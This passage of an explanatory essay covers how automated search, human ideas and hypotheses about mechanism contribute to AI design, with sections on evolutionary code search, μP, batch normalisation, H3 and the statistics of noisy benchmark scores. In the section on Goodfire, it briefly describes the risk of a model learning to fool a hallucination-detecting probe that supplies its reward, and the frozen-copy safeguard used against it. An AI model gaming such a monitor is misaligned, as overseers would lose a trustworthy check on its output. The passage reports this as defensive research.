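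Random search beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The sequential method won four, tied two and lost three. Random search lost clearly on the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher scores are better. ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955, while the two simple methods reached 0.8739 and 0.8795, both below the 0.8892 that people had achieved before AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so a second run might change several of these results.

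ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery added little on most of the problems, which is evidence for the weak version but not the strong one.

The team also tested the methods on ten machine-learning competitions, where the candidates were programs that train AI systems. Random search matched or beat AIDE, a purpose-built search system, in only two competitions, while the sequential method did so in six. Seeing earlier programs seems to have helped, even when nobody had selected them for their scores. Both simple methods also needed an extra step for the model to repair its code, because programs almost never ran at the first attempt.

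### Changing the space

The largest improvement on one of the nine problems came from changing the space. The problem concerns a constant $C$ for which

$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$$

holds for every function $f$ of a certain kind. Here $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, and $A(f)$ is the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on $C$, so the aim is to find one that makes the product small. Mathematicians had looked among functions of the form

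$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2} \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$.

With $N = 3$, people had reached a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials, whose large leading coefficients caused numerical errors at higher orders. With the same budget of 20 dollars, all three of their methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by a further 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by search in the old formulation.

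This is strong evidence for the weak version on this problem. All the methods had reached the same bound in the old space, so a better search procedure would probably not have helped. Adding more terms to the sum takes little insight, but somebody also had to work out why the calculation broke down with more terms, which the score didn't show. The search still contributed the right coefficients for the larger sum, which nobody knew until a program found them.

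### Hints and starting code

People can also put their ideas into the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result, suggests circles of different sizes, recommends thinking about corners and edges, and names a software package that can optimise the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in three out of three runs with this prompt, and in one out of three with a prompt that mostly just stated the problem.

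Six runs are very few. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in five chance that all three runs with hints succeeded. The same hints made the two simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that somebody wrote the prompt after seeing what ShinkaEvolve got wrong, so it corrected that system's mistakes and not the others'. If so, some of the success that people credit to the search came from the person who wrote the prompt.

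Starting code may matter even more than hints. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each word or symbol in a prompt influences the code that language models produce when writing optimisation algorithms. Across six open models, the example code and the short instruction to refine it or invent something new generally had the most influence, although the task description came close in some models. The example's score had the least influence in all six. A search may therefore use scores to decide which program to show the model, while the scores in the prompt have little effect on the code it writes.

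The team then built a simple search that keeps the best algorithm so far and requests one new one at a time. It starts from one of five strong human-designed algorithms and returns to one of them every ten rounds. With 100 proposals per run, it had the best average rank in five of six comparisons against six other methods, several of them more elaborate. The other methods started from a plain random-search program, so the comparison didn't test the search procedures alone. But it supports the weak version, because starting from good human code helped more than using a more sophisticated search without it.

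### Results that favour the search

Other results from 2026 suggest that the search procedure can matter a good deal. In *LEVI*, Tanveer (2026) compared his own search system of that name with others that used the same small language model and the same budget of 750 scored programs. One task was to order database transactions so as to avoid conflicts. Over three runs, LEVI averaged 67.6, against 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA. Since the model and the task were the same, the difference has to come from the search procedure.

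LEVI's main advantage came from its starting programs. It first asks a language model for a series of programs that differ in structure, and keeps even those that score badly. Without this step, its score on the transaction task fell from 68.3 to 62.8. On a task about scheduling work on cheap cloud computers, it fell from 50.2 to 42.3, close to the score before any optimisation. The language model still supplied the ideas, but the same model produced much better results when the procedure asked for varied programs and kept them.

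This is hard to reconcile with the claim that search procedures barely matter, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on mathematical bounds. Those experiments used a much stronger model, whose individual answers may already have contained most of the useful ideas. On a third task, balancing work between processors, Tanveer found that the small model alone got stuck at a score of 57.2, with programs that all had the same structure. Occasional proposals from a larger model raised the score to 63.9, so a good search procedure can't make up for every idea that the proposal generator lacks.

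Evidence against the strong version comes from hardware design. In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 20 problems, such as writing a rule for what a processor should keep in its fast memory. In one setting, the agents could test designs repeatedly in a simulator that people had prepared. In another, they had to submit a design without simulating anything. All four matched or beat the baseline designs when they could test. Without testing, only OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, did so, reaching 1.21 times the baseline.

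The other three agents did worse without search, so the ideas they began with weren't enough and feedback from the simulator made the difference. Each agent ran only once per problem and setting, but the pattern is plausible. The weak version also has some support. When agents received the simulator's code but had to set up their own experiments, many failed to set up useful ones, which shows how much the people who prepared the tests had contributed.

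### Comparing agents' designs with human ones

None of these experiments directly measures whether a design is new. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, tried to do so for six AI tasks, including recognising bird species, classifying emotions in text and forecasting the weather. They collected 327 entries for human methods and, with language models and human experts working together, divided the methods for each task into modules. A module is a step such as preparing the data or combining predictions, and each method makes one choice per module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

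$$d(m_1, m_2) = \sum_{v} \mathbb{1}\left[x_v(m_1) \ne x_v(m_2)\right]$$

where $x_v(m)$ is the choice that method $m$ makes for module $v$.

Six agents then worked on each task, once with a collection of human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. Each configuration had up to 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten solutions. Ten of the 72 matched or beat the best human result, but eight of those were on the emotion task. On one of the forecasting tasks, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's.

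The agents' designs mostly stayed close to human ones, with 45.3% making the same choices as some human method in every module and another 28.4% differing from the nearest one in a single module. Only 3.2% fell outside the design spaces that the team had derived from human work, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. The best method in each of the ten successful configurations combined the predictions of several models, a familiar way to improve accuracy.

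These ideas probably came from the language models' training. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations. Giving agents the human papers improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15.

The figure of 96.8% is less decisive than it seems, because a method still counts as inside the space if an agent invents a new choice for an existing module. Such choices made up 4.7% of the total. If each method had eight modules, there would be about one new choice for every 2.7 methods. The modules also leave out settings and smaller details of the code, where some useful inventions may lie.

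Ten solutions are also very few compared with the 1,773 experiments ASI-ARCH ran on a single kind of layer. The agents in *When AI Designs AI* didn't use even their ten attempts to explore widely, since the median configuration tried only 3.5 distinct combinations of choices. But a longer search might exhaust the familiar combinations and force the agents to try something else. One of the six agents, MLEvolve, was a purpose-built search system, and 57.2% of its methods differed from every human one in at least three modules, but it had the worst average rank of the six. Being different evidently doesn't ensure success, though one of the ten successes, on weather forecasting, did differ from the nearest human method in three modules.

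The most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. The team built the spaces from the human methods, so all of those methods fall inside by construction. Testing whether agents are less original than people would require building the spaces from older papers and checking where newer human papers fall. Most research recombines known parts, so perhaps 90% or more of new human methods would fall inside too. If they did, the 96.8% figure would be weak evidence of a difference between agents and people.

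The study therefore supports the weak version, since the agents drew heavily on human ideas and a few of their combinations did very well. It doesn't support the strong version, because finding a combination of familiar parts that beats the best human result is still an achievement.

### Where ASI-ARCH's ideas came from

Xu and colleagues ran their ASI-ARCH search for much longer and tried to trace its ideas by having a language model sort the components of every design by origin. A component could come from human papers the system consulted, its analysis of earlier experiments, or the model's own invention. Human papers accounted for 51.7% of the ideas across all 1,773 designs and 48.6% in the 105 best.

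This supports the weak version, and the true human share is probably larger, since an idea that seems original to the model may come from its training data. But the system was set up to look for relevant entries from the papers after each experiment and add them to the next prompt, so the share also depends on how often people had it do this.

The strong version is true only if nearly all the useful ideas were available before the search started. Analyses of ASI-ARCH's own experiments were not available then, because they depended on results from training the designs. But the classification rests on one language model's judgement, and a component can have several origins. A layer might take its basic form from a paper and a crucial change from a failed experiment, so assigning it to only one source would hide the other's contribution.

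## Designing from a hypothesis about internal mechanism

A hypothesis about how a network works can apply to designs that nobody has tried, as well as to those a search has already scored. It may help a designer rule out a design before training it, trace a failure to one part, or work out how a setting that suits a small model should change for a large one. If the hypothesis is right, this can take very few trials. But a design can succeed even when the hypothesis behind it is wrong, and then its success is a poor guide to the next design.

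### Starting weights for a deep network

A network's weights start as random numbers, and its designer has to choose how large they should be. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives a suitable scale for networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Take a unit with $n$ inputs. It computes $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$ and applies ReLU to the result. If the weights average zero and are independent of each other and of the inputs, the cross terms cancel on average, which leaves

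$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = n \operatorname{Var}(w)\, E[x^2]$$

Each input $x$ is the output of a ReLU in the layer below. The value that went into that ReLU was as likely to be negative as positive, so ReLU removed half of its mean square, and $E[x^2] = \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(y_{\text{below}})$. Putting the two together gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \tfrac12\, n \operatorname{Var}(w) \operatorname{Var}(y_{\text{below}})$$

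The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if $\tfrac12 n\operatorname{Var}(w) = 1$, so the weights should have variance $2/n$. For a unit with 512 inputs, that is a standard deviation of 0.0625.

An earlier rule, from Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, set the variance to $1/n$, based on a derivation that treated the units as linear. In a ReLU network, this rule halves the mean square at every layer, so after 50 layers the mean square is 2<sup>−50</sup> (about 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup>) of its first value. Almost the same calculation applies to gradients in the backward pass, so the early layers would receive practically no information about how to change.

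A team could look for the right variance by trial and error instead. If the variance is $c/n$, $L$ layers multiply the mean square by $(c/2)^L$. With five layers, any $c$ between about 1.3 and 3.2 keeps the mean square within a factor of ten of its starting value. With 50 layers, $c$ has to lie between 1.91 and 2.09. A team that tuned $c$ on five-layer networks might reasonably settle on 1.5, but in a 50-layer network that would shrink the mean square to less than a millionth of its starting value. The derivation gives $c = 2$ for any depth, without a search.

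Researchers can also use a hypothesis about mechanism to locate a fault. The VGG team had found that image networks with more than about eight convolutional layers were hard to train from scratch. The starting weights usually had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that, in a VGG network with ten convolutional layers, this setting would make the gradient at the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than it should be.

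They then trained a 30-layer network under each rule. It learned with variance $2/n$ but stalled completely with $1/n$. At 22 layers, both rules worked, although the error began to fall sooner under the new one. The derivation gives the rate at which the signal shrinks, but not how much it can shrink before training fails, so it couldn't have been used to predict that the old rule would fail somewhere between 22 and 30 layers.

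It also doesn't predict accuracy. The 30-layer network misclassified 38.56% of test images, while a 14-layer one misclassified 33.82%. Kaiming He and colleagues had removed an obstacle to training deep networks, but the extra depth didn't help in these experiments.

### How learning rates should change with width

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, extends the kind of reasoning behind the rule for starting weights to training. It addresses the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Trying many learning rates on a very large model is too expensive, so teams would like to find a good one on a small model and reuse it. But the best rate usually changes with width, the number of units in a layer.

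Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced μP in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They studied parametrisations, which are rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width. They proved that, as width approaches infinity, every stable and non-trivial rule in a broad class either lets the network's internal features keep changing as it learns or leaves them essentially fixed. The standard rule leaves them fixed, while μP lets every layer change as much as it can without the signal growing without limit.

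The reasoning depends on how sums grow. The sum of $n$ independent terms that average zero grows only as $\sqrt n$, because the terms largely cancel, whereas the sum grows as $n$ if the terms have the same sign. Starting weights are independent of the inputs, so their contributions largely cancel. But gradient descent computes each update from the inputs, so the update lines up with them and its effects add. A rule that keeps the signal steady at the start of training can therefore make the updates too strong in a wide network.

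*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, illustrates this with a very small network, $f(x) = (V \cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. Under the standard rule, the entries of $U$ have variance 1 and those of $V$ have variance $1/n$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ is a number that doesn't grow with width. The output becomes

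$$f(x) = (V\cdot U + \theta\, U\cdot U + \theta\, V\cdot V + \theta^2\, U\cdot V)\,x$$

The term $U \cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. Widening the network from 256 units to 8,192 makes the effect of this one step about 32 times as large. Under μP, the entries of $V$ start with variance $1/n^2$, the learning rate for $V$ is $1/n$, and the learning rate for $U$ is $n$. The two middle terms are then

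$$\theta\,\tfrac1n\, U\cdot U \approx \theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta\, n\, V\cdot V \approx \theta\, n \cdot n \cdot \tfrac{1}{n^2} = \theta$$

so the step has about the same effect at any width.

A team can use this analysis to adjust the learning rate as a model gets wider, but still has to find a good rate at one width. The experiments in *Tensor Programs V* used random search or a simple grid to find one on a small model.

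### What the 2022 experiments transferred

In the simplest comparison, the best learning rate for an image network under the standard rule shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still best at 8,192. The larger experiments copied several settings at once to the large model without tuning it.

| Large model | Tuned on | Measure | Baseline | Copied settings |
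|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40M parameters | 4M | BLEU (higher is better) | 35.00 | 35.33 |
| BERT-large, 350M | 13M | test loss | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 40M | validation loss | 2.03 | 1.98 |

The translation experiment is the cleanest. Both approaches had the same computing budget, enough for five trials on the full model or 64 on the small one. The scores are medians over 25 repetitions. Copying the small model's settings to the full model without μP made training diverge.

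The GPT-3 result is the most impressive, because the small model had 168 times fewer parameters and tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training run. It is also the least well controlled. The team discovered afterwards that its baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the model with copied settings trained at higher numerical precision. Some of the improvement may come from these differences.

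Industry adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published recipes have used variants of μP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the μP work, and configuration files suggest that xAI used it for Grok-2.

The theory in *Tensor Programs V* didn't explain why the best learning rate should stop changing as the model gets wider before the loss does. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have stopped changing, but if its loss had stopped changing too, nobody would need the large model.

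*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) turns this into a condition. Suppose the loss at width $n$ is about $n^{-\alpha}$ above its infinite-width value, and the best setting is about $n^{-\beta}$ away from its own infinite-width value. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its lowest point, so copying the best setting from a model of width $n$ to a much wider one adds about $n^{-2\beta}$ to the loss. For large enough compute budgets, tuning on a small model beats tuning directly when $2\beta > \alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, for example, quadrupling the small model's width cuts the loss gap to a quarter and the loss added by copying to a sixteenth.

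μP doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of a two-layer network, trained under μP, whose best learning rate jumps once the width passes 8,192, so tuning on narrower versions gives the wrong answer. For language models, they conjecture that a few dominant directions of change produce most of the improvement, behave alike at every width and therefore fix the best rate, while the many other directions supply the extra gains of a wider model. Their measurements on Llama-style models fit this. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) establishes that the best rate does settle in linear networks, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it settles fast enough to be useful.

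### Testing the explanation behind μP

Kosson and colleagues tested the assumption that updates stay lined up with the inputs. They trained Llama-style language models of different widths and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training.

The batch size helps explain why, because each update averaged over about a million tokens, while the layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. A token's own contribution to the update lines up with that token, but random interference from the other tokens can outweigh it, and the size of this interference depends on width. Soon the wide and narrow networks needed updates of the same size relative to their weights. μP divides the learning rate of a hidden layer by $m$ when the layer becomes $m$ times as wide, which would make the updates in the wide network too small.

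Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, corrects this. With AdamW, the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Practitioners had already noticed that μP transfers well only if they multiply $\lambda$ by $m$ when they divide $\eta$ by $m$. That leaves the product unchanged, so weight decay gradually cancels μP's adjustment. μP then only makes the start of training gentler, much like warm-up, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it.

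If this is right, a suitable warm-up should be able to replace μP's scaling of the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues tested this and found that the usual linear warm-up wasn't enough, even when it lasted for half the run, but an exponential one reproduced most of the benefit. μP was still slightly more stable at high learning rates.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, separated μP into its components in another way. They compared it with a standard rule that divides every layer's learning rate by the width. The two rules differ in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), the learning rate of the normalisation layers, the size of the last layer's starting weights, and a scaling factor inside attention. Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with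 all 16 combinations of these differences. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from the embedding's learning rate, and changing that alone made the standard rule about as good as μP.

This supports part of the original theory. An embedding looks up one row of a table instead of summing over the width, so its learning rate shouldn't shrink as the model widens. *Tensor Programs V* had predicted that lowering all the learning rates together would leave the word embeddings of a wide model almost untrained. But three other changes required by the theory made little difference here.

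These two results mostly concern different layers, so their explanations need not conflict. Kosson and colleagues varied the learning rate of the hidden and output layers but not of the embedding. Kalra and Barkeshli started from a rule that already reduced the hidden layers' rate, and found that the embedding needed an exception.

A rival method sets the learning rate without a hypothesis about mechanism. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained small models of four sizes at several learning rates and fitted a formula to the best rates. The formula lowers the rate by about 14% when the model doubles in size and by 22% when the amount of data doubles. Like a scaling law, it contains nothing about layers or what they do. The team used it to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and these models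 scored higher than models with settings from μP on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese.

This is a serious result against μP at a realistic scale. It doesn't show which part of the method failed, because the team had added rules for depth, weight decay and length of training. Training length is a plausible cause, since the original theory assumes a fixed number of training steps as width grows, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still describes longer training as a major challenge.

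Results elsewhere are also mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), the best learning rate varied about twofold across model sizes under μP and fivefold under the default rule, yet the default gave a lower loss at every size. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that the learning rate did not transfer in a type of transformer that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length until the researchers developed a new parametrisation for it. *LpWM* (2026), which applies μP to models that predict how an environment changes, reports transfer across width with occasional exceptions.

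*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the strongest recent result in favour. It extended the scaling rules to depth, batch size and training length. The team ran an evolutionary search on a model with 50 million parameters to choose separate learning rates, weight decay and other settings for 13 kinds of module. A model with one shared set of well-tuned settings needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. When the team carried both sets of settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the model with separate settings still trained 1.32 times as fast. Searching over so many settings would take too much compute at the larger scale, so the theory made the search practical. But the reduction in training time from separate settings shrank from about 57% at the small scale to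 24% at the large one.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no gain from using separate learning rates for four groups of a model's parameters. They varied only the learning rate, so the Apple team may have gained more from the other settings than from the learning rate.

### Batch normalisation

μP's stated mechanism turned out to be partly right. The explanation first given for batch normalisation fared worse. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced the method in 2015. For each unit, it takes the values that the current batch of examples produces, rescales them to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then applies a scale and shift that the network learns.

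Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that as the early layers of a network change during training, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, so the later layers must keep adjusting. They called this change in distribution internal covariate shift and designed batch normalization to reduce it. With batch normalization, one image network reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

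Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). After each normalisation they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step, which put the shift back. The network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and better than one without normalisation, even though its layers received less stable inputs than either. Reducing the shift therefore can't be the main reason the method works. They argued instead that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, which makes larger steps safe.

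A working design thus gives only limited support to the hypothesis that inspired it. Suppose a design has a 60% chance of working if its hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Seeing it work only doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis. Santurkar and colleagues ran a more informative test by disrupting the supposed mechanism while keeping the rest of the method in place.

The mistake didn't make batch normalisation any less useful, but a designer who believed the 2015 explanation might spend months on other ways to keep the distributions steady, with little reason to expect the same benefit.

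### An architecture based on a mechanism inside trained models

The hypotheses behind starting weights and μP came from mathematics. Researchers can also find a mechanism by examining trained networks and then design around it. In 2022, a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of trained transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

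In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding to try to improve state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that process long texts with less computation than attention but were worse at language. They trained these models on small artificial tasks, including one that imitates what an induction head does, and found that the models struggled to recall earlier tokens and to compare tokens from different places in the text.

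The team designed a layer called H3 to supply both abilities. One recurrence stores the preceding tokens. A multiplication pairs these with the current token, and a second recurrence stores the pairs. Another multiplication uses the current token to select the relevant ones. H3 matched attention on the artificial tasks. On a large collection of web text, its perplexity was within 0.4 of a transformer's, and a version with 125 million parameters that kept two attention layers had a perplexity 1.0 lower than the transformer's.

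The artificial tasks turned out to be too easy. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models and found that the best attention-free designs of this kind still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They traced 82% of the gap to one ability, recalling something that appeared earlier in the same text. On such recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free one with 1.4 billion. Real text often requires many recalls at different positions, which the earlier tasks hadn't tested. Adding a limited form of attention that depends on the input closed 97.4% of the gap.

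This is good evidence that a hypothesis about mechanism can help locate a fault. An overall perplexity score showed that the attention-free models were behind, but not that most of the deficit came from recall. Only experiments with real language revealed that the hypothesis was incomplete. The best results came from putting some attention back, so the work did more to explain what attention is for than to replace it.

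### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, a company that researches what happens inside trained networks (interpretability), hopes to use such findings far more widely. In February 2026, its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed steering what a model learns from each training example, which would change the learning process rather than the architecture.

The essay's example is arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire computes how one text would change the model and splits the change into components with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often label. Some components relate to mathematics, others to pirates, and others to incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". In principle, a person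 could then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest, or a language model could make such choices throughout training by following written principles.

Simply deleting the pirate components from the update doesn't work, because the model learns the same behaviour another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, but the essay doesn't explain how the ones used in this example work.

It also answers *The Bitter Lesson*. Goodfire wants to use additional computation to decide what backpropagation should change, rather than write human knowledge into networks by hand, and argues that this is the kind of general method Sutton favours. That is a fair reply to the charge of hand-coding, but the method helps only if the labels are accurate, and extra computation doesn't ensure that they are.

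Goodfire says its techniques can so far shape only "relatively simple behaviors", mostly by learning some things selectively, removing others and rewiring small circuits. It eventually wants to specify arbitrary complex computations and have training produce them reliably. It acknowledges that its tools describe networks mainly in terms of linear directions, although real representations often have a more complicated shape, and that a component's meaning can drift during training.

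The essay's most substantial result concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect them, and used its output as a reward. To keep the model from learning to fool the probe, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

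This is encouraging, but the essay doesn't report how many hallucinations the method removed or compare it with ordinary training given the same resources. Goodfire also concedes that familiar methods could solve the pirate problem, such as training on paired answers with and without the pirate talk. Independent researchers have tested μP at several scales and found that one of its central assumptions held for only a small part of training. Goodfire's claims will need similar tests, including disrupting the components it says it is controlling to see whether the benefit disappears.

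### Explaining what trial and error found

A sceptic could say that theory mostly follows practice. Batch normalisation is one example. Engineers also used warm-up, and strengthened weight decay alongside μP, before Kosson and colleagues explained why the combination helps. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges that practitioners had always guessed the settings of large models from small ones. Researchers discovered induction heads only because people had already built and trained transformers.

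Much of this is historically true, but not in every case. Kaiming He and colleagues derived the variance $2/n$ from how ReLU works, and the 30-layer network then trained where the older rule had failed. Yang and Hu proposed μP in 2020, in a study of infinitely wide networks, before they used it to tune large language models. One of its rules divides by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ inside attention, where $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The rule departed from standard practice for a theoretical reason, that those vectors become correlated during training, but Kalra and Barkeshli later found that it contributes little.

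An explanation that comes late can still be useful if it leads to a new prediction. From their account of weight decay, Kosson and colleagues inferred that a different warm-up could provide most of μP's benefit, and their experiment largely confirmed this. From Kalra and Barkeshli's result, someone with a standard transformer can learn which single learning rate to change. Neither team could have learned this just from the fact that μP scored well. But people may adjust a late explanation until it fits results they already know, so its success on new experiments should count for much more than its fit to old ones.

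These cases can't show how often mechanism hypotheses succeed. Researchers remember the derivation of $2/n$ because it worked, and rarely publish the ideas that led nowhere. To estimate the rate, they would have to write down their hypotheses before running the experiments and report all the results.

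## What a test score can and cannot establish

A design can win a search because it is good or because it was lucky. Training starts from random weights, tests contain a limited number of questions, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a design that scores 74 once might score 70 the next time. The more designs a team compares, the more luck is likely to have raised the winner's score.

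### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose the true quality of the designs in a space follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3. A team measures 100 designs once each and keeps the highest scorer. On average, the winner's score will be about 9.0 points above that of the average design, but its true quality will be only about 2.8 points higher.

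To derive this, let $q$ be how far a design's quality lies above the average, $e$ the error, and $s = q + e$ the score relative to the average. If $q$ and $e$ are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$, their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, which here is $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. The highest of $n$ values from a bell curve lies on average $z_n$ standard deviations above the mean. For 100 designs, $z_n$ is about 2.51, so the winner scores about 9.0 points above the average.

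Quality accounts for only part of the variance in scores, and designs with a score of $s$ have an average quality of

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,s$$

The fraction is 4/13 in this example, so less than a third of any apparent advantage is real. This holds for the winner too, because the other designs' scores carry no information about its quality. Multiplying the winner's average score by the fraction gives its true gain:

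$$G = \frac{z_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

Averaging $r$ runs of each design replaces $\tau^2$ with $\tau^2/r$, so a team with 900 runs can compare different ways of dividing them among designs.

| Designs | Runs of each | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Testing 900 designs once each produces the highest score, but a worse design than testing 100 of them nine times each. The team can do better still with the same 900 runs by testing 450 designs once and then giving the top 50 nine more runs each. The winner's true gain is then about 5.3 points.

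The best way to divide tests between new designs and repeat runs depends on the size of the measurement error. If the measurement error were only 0.5 points, testing 900 designs once would gain 6.2 points, and testing 100 of them nine times would gain 5.0. A team can estimate $\tau$ by running one design repeatedly, then subtract $\tau^2$ from the variance of all the scores to get $\sigma^2$. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

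A mechanism hypothesis can reduce the problem by shortening the list of candidates. If scores have an error of 3 points and all the designs are equally good, the best of 100 would look 7.5 points better than average, and the best of five would look 3.5 points better. Luck can still inflate the top score among five designs, so either team should retest its winner on runs that weren't used to choose it.

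### A search scored on thirty questions

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent programs. The programs answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. The searches scored candidates on three passes through the 2024 questions. The team then tested the winners on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

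The comparison included Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and a random search that drew 50 working programs from a language model and kept the highest scorer. It also included a simple program, written by hand, that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. All three searches did worse than this majority vote on the 2025 questions. The programs they selected lost more than 10 points of accuracy from one year to the next, while the majority vote lost only about 5. Harder questions therefore probably explain only part of the searches' decline.

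Luck seems to explain much of the rest. When the team ran the winners ten times instead of three, their accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had reported. Luck could plausibly have an effect this large. The team estimates that it takes more than 60 runs to measure the majority vote's accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so three runs give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 equally good programs were each measured with this much random error, the highest scorer would look about 5 points better than it was.

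The extra runs also removed any clear difference between the search methods. A run of ShinkaEvolve's program had a 49% chance of beating a run of random search's program. The design space contained a better program than those the searches returned, since a program that queries the model ten times and counts the answers stays within the limit on calls.

Running every program many more times would be expensive, because scoring one typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an evaluation cascade, which gives every program a short test and retests only the most promising. If every program gets three runs and the top fifth get ten more, the average is five runs per program, which costs half as much as running every program ten times.

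They also propose choosing by the "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of a program beats one run of every rival, with ties shared. If one program always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise, the second has the higher mean, 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of the time. Which is better depends on the use. Someone who will run the program thousands of times and wants as many correct answers as possible should still go by the mean.

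With both changes, random search found a program that beat all those from the original searches and held up on the 2025 questions. This is good evidence that the original searches had chosen badly. But even this much more careful search only found a program about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few minutes to program.

For final results, the team recommends at least 300 answers and a 95% confidence interval. Asking 30 questions ten times each meets this standard but is less informative than asking 300 different questions. Repetition averages out the model's randomness but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. If a program's chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, choosing 30 questions at random adds an error of $0.4/\sqrt{30}$, or about 7 percentage points, however often the program answers each one. Much of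 this error cancels when two programs answer the same questions, though those 30 may happen to favor one program.

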